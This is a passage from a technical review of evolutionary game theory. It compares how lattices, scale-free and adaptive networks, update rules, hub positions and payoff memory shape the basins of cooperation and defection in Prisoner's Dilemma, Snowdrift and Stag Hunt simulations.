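In the middle regime, almost every starting configuration leads to the same cooperation level, while in the other two the final level depends strongly on the start. For b below 8/5, for example, a single cooperator among defectors disappears in one step. A two-by-two square of cooperators takes over if b < 3/2 and disappears if b > 3/2, because each of its members earns 3 and the defectors beside it earn 2b. At b = 1.55, four cooperators in a square vanish, but six in a two-by-three block spread across the lattice.

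But full cooperation is almost never the final state. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 8b, which no cooperator can match, so it never switches. If b < 6/5, its eight neighbours copy it, then switch back, and repeat this forever. Nearly all random starts lead to mixed states, so the basins of full cooperation and full defection explain very little of the cooperation level on this lattice. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein used the same kind of payoff comparison in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* to derive five regimes for a deterministic lattice game. Defectors take over completely in only one of them. In the others, cooperators survive as a majority in large areas or as a minority in small clusters.

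### Does everyone have to update at once?

A year later, Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that Nowak and May's result depended on all players updating at once, whereas in most social settings people act at different times, each seeing a slightly different situation. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, a 99-by-99 lattice of cooperators with a single defector in the middle, but let at most one player update at a time. Everyone was defecting after about 100 generations, whereas simultaneous updating had produced an elaborate symmetrical pattern in which both strategies survived. Huberman and Glance report that the same collapse happened from any starting state with at least one defector. In that game, one-at-a-time updating therefore put every state except full cooperation in the basin of full defection.

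Simultaneous updating keeps the fronts between cooperators and defectors straight, and cooperators do best along straight fronts. The payoffs help to explain why. If only one defector in the front row switches to cooperation, it earns 3 (without self-play and with S = 0), while the defectors beside it earn 4b. Its best-paid cooperating neighbour earns 6, so it switches back to defection if b > 3/2. Any defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 5b, which is more than any cooperator can earn if b > 8/5.

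Huberman and Glance also let players respond to out-of-date payoffs, a crude form of payoff memory. Some cooperation then survived one-at-a-time updating, and more survived when the delay was longer.

Huberman and Glance's paper became a standard reference for the claim that results in such models depend on whether players update synchronously or asynchronously. Nowak, May and Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that cooperation survives under many other conditions, and later studies disagreed about how far the objection extends. Roca and colleagues settled much of this by running their whole grid of games with both kinds of updating on eight-neighbour lattices. Under proportional imitation, the final states were nearly identical, and so was the path to them when time was counted in updates per player. Under imitate-the-best, the main differences were in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and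 T above about 5/3. This region contains roughly a tenth of the Snowdrift games they covered, including the game that Huberman and Glance studied.

The objection therefore holds for a small set of games under one update rule, but this set borders on the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b above 5/3, which is a third of the range that most network studies examine. The network also matters, since on a complete graph the timing of updates decides the outcome of Snowdrift under imitate-the-best. Cooperators can also spread on a lattice when players update one at a time. In Nowak's simulation of this case with b = 1.59, a three-by-three cluster of cooperators invades a population of defectors, though its outline is ragged.

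### Which effects survive a change of rule

Roca and colleagues also tested two rules that lie between proportional imitation and imitate-the-best. In one, a player applies the proportional rule to all its neighbours at once, which makes a switch more likely. This hardly changed the results. The other is the Moran rule, which works like imitation updating with strong selection but still lets players copy someone who earns less. The table compares eight-neighbour lattices with a well-mixed population that also starts with half cooperators.

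| Game | Proportional imitation | Moran rule | Imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | much more cooperation | somewhat more | almost full cooperation |
| Snowdrift | less cooperation | little change | more in most games, less at high T |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | almost no change | almost no change | more if S is near 0 and T near 1 |
| Harmony | no change | no change | no change |

The gain in cooperation in the Stag Hunt appears under every update rule. The Stag Hunt already has two basins in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone, so a lattice can increase cooperation just by moving the border between them. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no basin of full cooperation in a well-mixed population, so the lattice has none to enlarge. Cooperators can still survive on a lattice under imitate-the-best, because the rule makes them advance in straight rows, but any randomness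 in copying breaks up the rows.

Other work on the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with this. EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, gives T < S + 5/3 as the approximate limit for clusters of cooperators to survive under a deterministic rule, and notes that noise in copying or timing tends to shrink the range of payoffs where they survive. Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* found that, with random copying in random order, the share of cooperators falls continuously from 1 to 0 as temptation rises. Cooperators survive on the lattice for some payoffs, but Roca and colleagues point out that such games take up a very small part of the Prisoner's Dilemma square.

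The update rule also resolves a well-known contradiction. Nowak and May had found that lattices greatly increase cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that lattices often reduce it in Snowdrift, even though Snowdrift is friendlier to cooperators. They attributed the difference to the payoffs, which in Snowdrift keep clusters from growing. But Nowak and May had used imitate-the-best, while Hauert and Doebeli had used proportional imitation. *Evolutionary game theory* compares both games under both rules. In Snowdrift games with S = 2 − T, the lattice raises cooperation up to T ≈ 1.7 under imitate-the-best, but only up to T ≈ 1.15 under proportional imitation. Under the same rule, the two games respond to T in a similar way.

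Roca and colleagues say their results refute Hauert's 2002 survey, which they read as claiming that the update rule hardly matters. Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Hauert wrote that the results were almost independent of the "update rule of the lattice", meaning whether players revise their strategies all at once or one at a time, and Roca and colleagues found much the same. Hauert also reported that more randomness in the players' own rules brings the results closer to those of a well-mixed population and leaves cooperators hardly able to persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

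The strength of selection, β, also matters. Under the Fermi rule, an eight-neighbour lattice with β = 10 gives results close to those of proportional imitation. As β falls to 1 and then 0.1, the effect of the lattice shrinks, and its effects on Stag Hunt and Snowdrift become similar in size, as weak-selection theory predicts. When players copy almost at random, a cluster's high payoffs have little influence on whether neighbouring players copy its strategy.

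### More rules and more starting fractions

Hofmann, Chakraborty and Sycara (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared seven update rules in populations that started with 10 to 90 percent cooperators. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, and networks of 750 and 1,000 players. For five of the rules and three of the networks, the table gives the starting fractions of cooperators from which cooperation ended higher than it began.

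| Rule | Four-neighbour grid | Small-world | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 0.3 to just under 0.9 | none | none |
| Copy the best neighbour with Fermi probability | none | above 0.5 | none |
| Proportional imitation | none | none | none |
| Copy the strategy with the higher total payoff nearby | 0.6 and above | 0.6 and above | 0.6 and above |
| Switch only if own payoff has fallen | 0.5 and below | 0.5 and below | 0.7 and below |

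On the grid, the deterministic rule sustained cooperation and its random counterparts did not, as in the simulations of Roca and colleagues. Imitate-the-best also failed to sustain cooperation when 90 percent of players started as cooperators. Defectors are so rare in that start that most of them have four cooperating neighbors to exploit at once.

The fourth rule turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game with two basins. A player adds up the payoffs of all the cooperators in its neighbourhood, does the same for the defectors, and adopts the strategy with the larger sum. A strategy therefore gains simply by being common. If a fraction x of players cooperate everywhere, cooperators have the larger sum when

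x² > (1 − x)[1.2x + 0.1(1 − x)],

which is true for x above 0.56. In the simulations on random networks, every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, and the switch came between 55 and 60 percent cooperators. The last rule in the table has no such threshold. Each network reached its own final level of cooperation from every starting fraction, because a player surrounded by defectors can still switch to cooperation when its payoff falls.

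Hofmann and colleagues suggest that clustering hurts cooperation on small-world networks, which seems to contradict Roca and colleagues. In Hofmann's example, adding one link to a grid changes the final level of cooperation from 84 percent to zero. But the link gives a defector another cooperating neighbour and raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.7, so the harm may come from the extra neighbour rather than the triangle. Hofmann's networks also differ in degree. Linking each pair of players with probability 0.05 gives an average of about 37 neighbours among 750 players and 50 among 1,000, compared with four on the grid. Roca and colleagues separate the effects of clustering and degree better because they compare networks of equal degree.

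Feng (2024), in *Analysis and Modelling of Networked Evolutionary Game Theory*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma with players who copy the highest earner. On grids larger than a certain size, cooperators and defectors could coexist forever.

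## Why do hubs split the outcome between full cooperation and full defection?

In comparisons between lattices and random regular networks, every player has the same number of links. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that cooperators do much better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift on scale-free networks, where the numbers of links are very unequal, than on regular ones. They used the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and proportional imitation. Later studies found that hubs can also lead a whole population to full defection, and that the outcome depends heavily on which strategy the hubs hold early in a run.

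### What happens around a hub

Suppose a defecting hub and a cooperating hub are neighbours in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1.5. Each has 20 neighbours, ten of them cooperators. The defecting hub earns 15 and the cooperating hub 10. Most of their neighbours have only a few links and earn much less, so they tend to copy the hub next to them. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator that earns 1 and compares its payoff with the defecting hub's copies that hub with probability (15 − 1) / (20 × 1.5), or 0.47.

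Being copied raises the cooperating hub's payoff and lowers the defecting hub's. Suppose that after some steps 18 neighbours of the cooperating hub cooperate, while the defecting hub has only two cooperating neighbours, one of them the other hub. The cooperating hub now earns 18 and the defecting hub earns 3. If the defecting hub draws the cooperating one, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.5. At the start, the cooperating hub would have switched to defection with probability 0.17 if it had drawn the defecting one. On average, each hub draws the other once in 20 steps and a player with two links draws its hub once in two steps, so the players with two links usually change before the hubs do.

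Poncela and colleagues describe a positive feedback that works for cooperating hubs and fails for defecting ones. The more a defector earns, the more likely its neighbours are to copy it, which lowers its later earnings.

A cooperating hub can still lose if too few of its neighbours cooperate, and how many it needs depends strongly on S. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, and one of them is a defector with no other cooperating neighbour. The defector earns T, so it copies the hub only if the hub earns more than T. In the weak game with b = 1.25, the hub needs only two cooperating neighbours, whatever its degree. In a strict game with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, the hub loses 0.25 on each defecting neighbour and needs 22 cooperating ones. A few scattered cooperators will rarely give a hub that many cooperating neighbours, while a large minority often will, so a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network with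 hubs can have a threshold fraction of cooperators.

A cooperating hub can convert another hub directly if the two are linked, as hubs usually are in the Barabási–Albert model. Santos and colleagues compared these networks with scale-free networks that had the same degree distribution but random links. On the Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators eliminated defectors in the whole range of Snowdrift games and in some Stag Hunts where the two coexisted on the randomly linked networks. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, also found that cooperation dropped when they shuffled the links, and traced the drop to cooperators splitting into separate clusters.

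The advantage of hubs also depends on whether players add up their payoffs or average them. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, found that a change in the details of interaction can entirely remove the cooperative advantage of unequal networks, even if it makes no difference when everyone has the same degree. Averaging payoffs instead of adding them is one such change, and on the ten-player star it reduced the basin of full cooperation from 502 states to one.

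### The average gradient of selection

The fraction of cooperators alone doesn't show whether cooperation will grow on a network, so Pinheiro and colleagues average over many arrangements that have the same number of cooperators. They call the result the average gradient of selection, and they compute it by simulation under the Fermi rule:

1. In a given state, work out for each player the probability that it would change strategy if it revised now. This is the sum of the copying probabilities for all neighbours with the other strategy, divided by the player's degree.
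2. Add these probabilities over all defectors and divide by N, the number of players. This is the chance that the next update adds a cooperator. The same sum over cooperators gives the chance of losing one.
3. Subtract the second chance from the first. A positive result means that cooperation tends to grow from this state.
4. Average the results over every visit to a state with the same number of cooperators, in many runs on many networks.

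In a ten-player star, the average gradient for a given number of cooperators depends on how often the hub cooperates. Take T = 1.25, S = −0.25 and β = 1, with six cooperators. If the hub cooperates, it earns 4, each of the four defecting leaves earns 1.25, and the gradient is +0.37. If the hub defects, it earns 7.5, each of the six cooperating leaves earns −0.25, and the gradient is −0.60. When the six cooperators are in random positions, the hub cooperates 60 percent of the time, and the average gradient is about −0.02. If the hub cooperated 90 percent of the time, the average would be +0.28. The same number of cooperators can therefore have a different average gradient later in a run, once hubs have become more likely to cooperate.

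Pinheiro and colleagues used populations of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. They set R = 1, P = 0, T = B and S = 1 − B, so raising B both increases the temptation to defect and lowers the payoff for cooperating with a defector. They ran 20 million simulations on 1,000 networks of each kind, starting from every possible fraction of cooperators, and followed each simulation for 100,000 single updates, an average of 100 per player.

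On networks where everyone has four neighbours, the gradient is positive at low and middle fractions of cooperators and negative at higher ones. The population moves towards the point where the gradient turns negative and stays near it for a long time, as in Snowdrift. This point is lower when B is larger. There is also a threshold very close to zero, because a lone cooperator always does worse than its neighbours, but it has little effect.

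The mixture takes time to form. In two runs at B = 1.01 that began with half the players cooperating at random positions, the number of cooperators fell at first because there were no clusters yet and the gradient was negative almost everywhere. Copying then produced clusters, the gradient became positive at low fractions of cooperators, and both runs settled at the resulting mixture.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation doesn't predict this. The payoffs are those of a donation game with benefit B and cost B − 1. For this game the equation gives no mixed state, and under the Fermi rule it predicts full defection. However, the equation assumes weak selection, whereas Pinheiro and colleagues used β = 1 and β = 10 on these networks.

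On Barabási–Albert networks, the gradient is negative below a threshold and positive above it almost all the way to full cooperation, as in a Stag Hunt. Cooperators can take and keep the hubs only above the threshold, and cooperation then spreads quickly through the hubs' many neighbours. The threshold is higher when B is larger, which is consistent with the calculation for the hub with 100 neighbours.

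The threshold also falls during a run. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs at B = 1.25 and β = 0.1, both starting with cooperators in half the positions, chosen at random. In one, the fraction of cooperators stayed high long enough for the threshold to drop below it, and the population reached full cooperation. In the other, the fraction stayed below the threshold throughout, and the population reached full defection.

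If a basin of attraction is defined as a set of starting states, the basins are fixed once the network and the rule are fixed. Pinheiro and colleagues describe basins that evolve in time, but under this definition the change is in the threshold, the number of cooperators typically needed for cooperation to spread. It changes because the same number of cooperators usually occupies better positions twenty generations into a run than at the start. The gradient is also an average, so cooperation can still fail in a single run that is above the threshold if defectors happen to hold the largest hubs.

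### How far the hubs' starting strategies decide the result

The scale-free runs used a smaller β than the runs on equal-degree networks, so the two differed in more than the inequality of degree. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, kept β fixed and varied only the inequality of the network. Each newcomer linked to two existing players, and a parameter α set how strongly it favoured older ones. With α = 0, newcomers chose at random, and with α = 0.5, degrees were spread about as widely as in a Barabási–Albert network. With β = 0.3 and the same payoffs as before at B = 1.25, the gradient had a single threshold for most levels of inequality. The populations therefore ended in full cooperation or full defection, and Pinheiro and Hartmann interpreted the cooperation level as the probability of full cooperation.

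They then tested whose starting strategy predicted the result. They sorted players into three classes by degree and defined hubs as players with more than two thirds of the highest degree in the network. For each class, they computed a correlation that equals 1 if the population always ends with the strategy that the class started with, and 0 if there is no relation. The correlation was strong for hubs and weak for the other two classes where the population could end in either full cooperation or full defection, but no class's starting strategy predicted the result where one of these outcomes always won.

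When a few hubs settle the outcome, runs that start with nearly the same fraction of cooperators can end at opposite extremes, even on a very large scale-free network. If a coin toss sets each player's starting strategy, the overall fraction of cooperators hardly varies between runs in a large population, but the strategies of a few hubs vary much more. If a majority of five hubs decided the outcome, starts with 50 percent cooperators would end in full cooperation half the time, and starts with 60 percent would do so 68 percent of the time, however many other players there were. If a majority of 1,000 players decided instead, the second figure would be almost 100 percent.

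Hubs alone don't decide the outcome, because a cooperating hub has no income if all its neighbours defect. Pinheiro and Hartmann also varied the starting fraction of cooperators and found that cooperation needs a minimum number of them in the whole population, and more inequality when B is higher.

More inequality widens the range of B in which cooperation sometimes wins, but beyond some point it narrows the range in which cooperation always wins. At β = 0.3, the range in which it always wins was widest for α between 0.6 and 0.9. In very large networks, those values correspond to degree distributions somewhat more unequal than the Barabási–Albert one. In a very unequal network, a few unlucky coin tosses for the top players are enough to make cooperators lose a game they would otherwise win. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) reports that raising inequality likewise helped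 cooperation slightly at first and then hindered it, in games where groups contribute to a common pot on networks of 100 players.

### Runs that end at neither extreme

The weak Prisoner's Dilemma gave a different result. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues simulated the game under proportional imitation on Barabási–Albert and random networks of 4,000 players with four neighbours on average. Each player started as a cooperator or defector with equal probability. After at least 5,000 generations, when the cooperation level had stopped drifting, they tracked every player for another 10,000. Some always cooperated, some always defected, and for a wide range of b the largest group kept switching between the two.

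Permanent cooperators and permanent defectors are never neighbours, because whichever earned less would eventually copy the other, so players who switch strategies always lie between them. According to Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, a cluster of permanent cooperators lasts if each member has at least b times as many cooperating neighbours as any defector next to it. At b = 1.5, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours is safe from a defector with two, and one with 30 is safe from a defector with 20. Hubs are therefore the hardest players to convert.

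On the Barabási–Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single cluster that contained the hubs, while the permanent defectors were scattered across several clusters. As b rose, the cooperator cluster gradually lost its outer members. Random networks usually had several clusters of permanent cooperators. More of the members of these clusters had neighbours that switched strategies, and the clusters collapsed over a narrow range of b.

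Loops help to explain the difference, since players on a loop of cooperators earn at least 2 from each other. Ignoring constant factors, the number of loops of length L is (log N)^L on the scale-free networks and 3^L on the random ones. With 4,000 players, this gives about 570 triangles on the scale-free networks and 27 on the random ones. Loops also explain why the probability of finding any permanent cluster of cooperators on random networks dropped abruptly to zero at b = 2. A defector attached to a loop by one link earns b, so when b is above 2 it earns more than the players on the loop. On scale-free networks, the probability was still 1 at b above 2.

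Links between hubs also affect how many players settle permanently on one strategy. Poncela and colleagues (2009) found that when links were shuffled, permanent cooperators were rarer than on either Barabási–Albert or random networks, and players who kept switching strategies made up most of the population for b between 1.2 and 1.9. Nearly all the cooperation there came from these switching players.

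### Payoffs, update rule or run length?

The studies on Barabási–Albert networks agree that cooperators end up on the hubs when cooperation survives, but they disagree about whether runs reach full cooperation or full defection. The studies differ in payoffs, update rule and run length, and run length explains the least of this disagreement. Pinheiro and colleagues followed each run for 100 generations to compute the gradient, while Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, who found mixed states, followed each run for at least 15,000, so the mixed states don't come from stopping earlier than the other study did.

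A third study, *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* by Chen, Fu and Wang, used the weak game, as Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues did, but with the Fermi rule. Its networks were also of the Barabási–Albert type, with 3,000 players. The table sorts the results by payoffs and rule.

| Payoffs | Fermi rule | Proportional imitation |
|---|---|---|
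| Strict (S = 1 − B) | full cooperation or full defection (Pinheiro and colleagues) | two basins, but the upper state can stop just short of full cooperation (Pinheiro and colleagues) |
| Weak (S = 0) | 100 percent cooperators in the time courses shown for b = 1.1 and b = 1.4 (Chen and colleagues) | permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switching players (Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues) |

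Proportional imitation leaves mixtures of cooperators and defectors with both kinds of payoff, so the update rule seems to decide whether a run can reach full cooperation or full defection. One reason is that under proportional imitation nobody copies a player who earns less. If players revise one at a time, the last defector has only cooperating neighbours, so it earns b times its degree, while each neighbour earns its own degree minus one. At b = 1.5, a defector with two links earns 3, so it switches only if it has a neighbour with at least five links. If everyone in the network has the same degree, the last defector never switches, because no neighbour earns more than it does. On a scale-free network, most players with few links are next to a hub, but some are not, and small pockets of defection persist around them.

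Full defection can never occur if a cluster of cooperators meets the condition of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, which is that no neighbour outside the cluster has enough links to break it.

Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a defector who earns 6 copies a cooperator who earns 3 about 5 percent of the time. Such mistakes remove the last defectors and can also break up clusters of cooperators. Mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues used β = 8, at which this one almost never happens. The rules also differ in speed. Proportional imitation divides the payoff gap by the larger degree, which slows down every exchange with a hub, while under the Fermi rule with β = 8 a player who is compared with a hub that earns much more almost always copies it. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues updated all players at once, so several remaining defectors could in principle switch together.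 Some of their mixed states may therefore be slow routes to full cooperation.

Payoffs matter more for where the border between the basins lies. In an earlier study, Poncela and colleagues found that some cooperation survived on scale-free networks from any starting fraction of cooperators above zero. They used the weak game, in which a hub needs only two or three cooperating neighbours, whereas the strict game of Pinheiro and colleagues has a clear threshold. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues report that their results also hold when S is slightly negative, but S = −0.25 is not slight for a hub with 100 neighbours, which can lose up to 25 points.

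*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) studies players on a scale-free network who contribute to shared pots, which are multiplied by a factor r and divided equally. At r = 3, runs ended in either full defection or high but incomplete cooperation, in which the hubs cooperated and a few players with few links still defected. When players also tended to conform to those around them, every run ended in either full defection or full cooperation.

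### Who starts on the hubs

If a few players have so much influence, their starting strategies can matter more than the starting fraction of cooperators. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing defectors at random, on the players with the most links, or on the players with the fewest. They ran the weak game for 11,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 1,000.

With cooperators on the hubs, cooperation stayed high for almost every b, even when most players started as defectors. This placement also reached full cooperation fastest. With defectors on the hubs, cooperation was fragile and vanished at every b once more than half the players started as defectors. Random placement gave results between these two. When cooperators were rare, its results varied widely between runs because chance determined whether any cooperators landed on a hub.

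The limit of one half follows from the way these networks grow. Each new player links to two existing players, who then have at least three links each. Two players with exactly two links are therefore never neighbours. In a large network of this kind, half of all players have exactly two links. If defectors occupy the better-connected half, cooperators have only defecting neighbours and earn zero, while every defector next to a cooperator earns at least b. In the network of 3,000 players, 1,500 cooperators placed this way lose, although far fewer can win if they occupy the hubs.

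Such a start is practically impossible in a random draw, so a basin size computed from coin-toss starts gives it almost no weight, even though it belongs to the basin of full defection. Basin size describes typical random starts, so it is a poor guide when someone chooses where to put the first cooperators.

Poncela and colleagues found that on scale-free networks with b below about 1.7, permanent cooperators appeared at every degree, and their number rose moderately with the starting fraction of cooperators. Above 1.7, every player above a certain degree was a permanent cooperator, almost no player below it was, and the starting fraction hardly mattered. Starting with more defectors mainly turned players who would otherwise have kept switching strategies into permanent defectors.

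Poncela and colleagues (2009) tried to predict the outcome from the fraction of cooperators at each degree, treating all players of the same degree alike. Their equations described the dynamics well when every player above a chosen degree started as a cooperator and everyone else as a defector, but failed to reproduce the simulated cooperation level for arbitrary starting conditions. When some players of a given degree cooperate and others don't, the outcome therefore depends on which of them are neighbours as well as on how many hubs cooperate.

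Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether cooperation spreads more easily from hubs. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) started with 5 percent cooperators in a population that played in groups, with some players belonging to very many groups. Full cooperation took over at a much lower benefit-to-cost ratio when the cooperators started on these hubs than when they started on the players with the fewest groups. Starting on the players with the fewest groups required a higher ratio than in a well-mixed population. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) placed a single cooperator on each position of 31 small networks in turn and calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection helps cooperation take over. This ratio tended to be modestly higher when the cooperator had many neighbours.

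Hubs may split the outcome between full cooperation and full defection because a lone cooperator on a hub fares worse than a group of cooperators on hubs. The lone cooperator bears the cost of cooperating with every neighbour and receives nothing, so the more neighbours it has, the worse it does at first. If 5 percent of the players cooperate and they occupy the most connected positions, many of them share groups and benefit from each other's cooperation from the start.

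### When players can replace their links

In all these models the network stays fixed. Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, let 1,000 players change it. On its turn, a player considered dropping a link with probability q. Otherwise it picked a random neighbour and copied it with a probability that grew with the payoff gap between them. Each player kept a trust value for every neighbour, which rose or fell with what it earned from that neighbour, and it was most likely to try to drop the neighbours it trusted least. The neighbour could refuse. A player who dropped a link usually replaced it with one to a neighbour's neighbour.

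Every run of both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt ended in full cooperation or full defection. One Stag Hunt had R = 1, T = 2/3, P = 1/3 and S = 0. Rescaled so that P = 0, this game has T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, and its well-mixed threshold is 0.50. When half the players cooperated at the start, about half the runs reached full cooperation at q = 0.2. The population ended in full cooperation at q = 0.5, and more clearly so at q = 0.8. Pestelacci and colleagues conclude that replacing links enlarges the cooperative basin.

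The size of the change is harder to judge because all these runs began at the well-mixed threshold, where a small shift has the largest possible effect. If link replacement had lowered the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.45, nearly every run would still have ended in full cooperation. But the basin of full cooperation, measured over evenly drawn starting fractions, would have grown by only five percentage points.

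A limiting case shows why the threshold should fall. According to *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, when links change much faster than strategies, the effect is the same as rescaling the payoffs. Suppose cooperators drop defectors sooner, so that a link between a cooperator and a defector exists only half as often as a link between two cooperators. In the game with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, this halves T to 0.25 and S to −0.25, and the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

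Replacing links can also create the unequal degrees that scale-free models assume from the start. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, players began with similar degrees, which became unequal as soon as players could replace links at all. Pestelacci and colleagues found the same in games where cooperation was hard to reach. Some cooperators in these games acquired many cooperating neighbours, though the networks did not become scale-free.

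Not every model with changing links ends in full cooperation or full defection. In *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (2009), players are more likely to keep their links if their strategy has been earning more on average. When this bias was strong, the simulated populations cycled repeatedly between cooperation and defection, and the degrees of cooperators and defectors changed along with the cycles.

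## What happens to the basins as the temptation to defect grows?

Raising the temptation to defect, b, always increases what a defector earns from a cooperator, but its effect on the basins depends on the network and the update rule. Zhang and colleagues made the most direct claim about this effect, arguing that on scale-free networks the basin of full defection grows with b, so more runs end in full defection.

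### The rule and the simulations

All the networks in the study have 1,024 players and 3,072 links, an average of six links per player. In the regular networks, every player has six neighbours. In the scale-free networks, each new player links to three existing ones. A run lasts 51,000 rounds. In each round, each player adds its payoffs to a running total, then adopts the strategy with the higher average total in its neighbourhood, itself included, or keeps its own if the averages are equal. All totals reset to zero after every λ rounds.

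The payoff memory, λ, is the number of rounds over which players add up their payoffs before starting again from zero. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a football season, in which clubs add up points over 38 rounds and then start again. But players revise their strategies after every round, so with λ = 30 the first comparison after a reset covers one round of payoffs and the last one before the next reset covers thirty.

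A player keeps its running total of points when it switches strategy. A player who defects for 20 rounds, earning 5 each time, then switches to cooperation counts as a cooperator with 100 points. Its neighbours include those points in the cooperators' average, although the player earned them by defecting.

### Results from b = 1.5 to b = 1.9

At b = 1.5, memory greatly raised cooperation on the scale-free networks. At b = 1.6 and 1.7, the basin of full defection was already large enough to hold down average cooperation on these networks, so Zhang and colleagues place the start of the reversal at about 1.6. At b = 1.9, average cooperation on the scale-free networks stayed close to zero even with a long memory. At the same b, the small-world and random networks, where runs were drawn to neither full cooperation nor full defection, had low cooperation without memory and fairly high cooperation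 with a long one.

Two older rules, proportional imitation and imitate-the-best, were also run on the same networks with the same memory at b = 1.9. Under proportional imitation, scale-free networks remained the best for cooperation. Few cooperators survived on the regular and random networks under either rule, even with a long memory.

### Why averaging makes hubs sensitive to b

A ten-player star shows how this rule makes a cooperating hub depend on the temptation. Suppose the hub and k of the nine leaves cooperate. The hub earns k, each cooperating leaf earns 1 and each defecting leaf earns b. When the hub revises, the cooperators in its neighbourhood are itself and the k leaves, and their average is 2k/(k + 1). The defecting leaves average b. The hub keeps cooperating only if

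2k/(k + 1) ≥ b, or k ≥ b/(2 − b).

If the hub still cooperates after this comparison, the defecting leaves copy it and everyone cooperates one step later. If the hub defects, at the start or after the comparison, the population ends in full defection. Memory length makes no difference, because the first round determines the outcome.

| b | Cooperating leaves the hub needs | Starts ending in full cooperation, out of 1,024 | Same count under imitate-the-best |
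|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 466 | 502 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 382 | 502 |
| 1.7 | 6 | 130 | 502 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 1 | 502 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 1 | 502 |

Under imitate-the-best, the hub compares its payoff k with b, so two cooperating leaves are enough to keep it cooperating at every b in the table. The averaging rule combines the hub's high payoff with the low payoffs of its cooperating neighbours, so the basin of full cooperation shrinks from 46 percent of all states at b = 1.5 to a single state at b = 1.8.

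Larger hubs pass the test more easily. A hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators, has far more than the 19 cooperators it needs at b = 1.9. But large hubs are rare. When half the population cooperates, a player needs about six links to have the three cooperating neighbours required at b = 1.5, and about 38 links to have the 19 required at b = 1.9. In a scale-free network grown in this way, about 29 percent of players have at least six links, but fewer than 1 percent have at least 38. In a real network the neighbours also earn from their other links, so these figures only suggest why the basin of full defection might grow so quickly between b = 1.5 and b = 1.9.

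Temptation can also matter on a network without hubs. One example is a long ring where each player has three neighbours on either side, the usual starting point for a small-world network, and no memory of past payoffs. A lone defector earns 6b, more than any cooperator, so its six neighbours all defect in the next round. In this block of seven, the three players at each end compare themselves with cooperators who earn more on average, and they switch back. The middle player has only defectors as neighbours, so it keeps defecting.

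Whether defection spreads beyond the block depends on b. The third cooperator from the block's edge has one defector in its neighbourhood, who earns 3b, and the six cooperators there earn an average of 5. If b is below 5/3, this player keeps cooperating, and the population returns to one defector and keeps alternating between one and seven defectors. If b is above 5/3, this player defects, becomes a lone defector further out, and starts a new block. Defection then spreads around the ring, leaving behind a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors.

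### Does the evidence support the basin explanation?

Zhang and colleagues plotted the final fraction of cooperators in their runs, rounded to about the nearest tenth, but didn't report how many runs ended in exactly full cooperation or full defection. A run that ends with 40 cooperators among 1,024 players appears at zero on such a plot, so the points at zero may include runs in which small groups of cooperators survived. Counting the runs that ended in each state would have been easy, and with 1,000 runs per setting, it would have measured each basin fairly precisely.

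The weak effect of the starting fraction of cooperators is harder to reconcile with two basins. If a threshold fraction separated them, raising the starting fraction past it would switch the outcome from full defection to full cooperation. Zhang and colleagues found no such switch. There could still be two basins if the arrangement of cooperators, rather than their number, decides which basin a start belongs to. This is an inference, since they didn't vary the arrangement while holding the number fixed, but it is plausible given how much the strategies of a few hubs can matter.

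A simpler possible explanation is that the simulations varied the starting fraction of cooperators only at b = 1.9, where average cooperation on the scale-free networks was close to zero. If nearly every start there lies in the basin of full defection, neither the number nor the arrangement of cooperators can make much difference. Varying the starting fraction at about b = 1.5 or 1.6, where the basin of full defection is smaller, would be more informative.

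Zhang and colleagues also report that cooperators no longer concentrate on hubs. At b = 1.9 and λ = 30, cooperators had the same degree distribution as all players. This is weak evidence on scale-free networks, because when a run ends in full cooperation the two distributions must match, even if cooperators were concentrated on hubs earlier in the run. The match is stronger evidence on the small-world and random networks, where the final states were mixtures of cooperators and defectors, but those networks have no large hubs.

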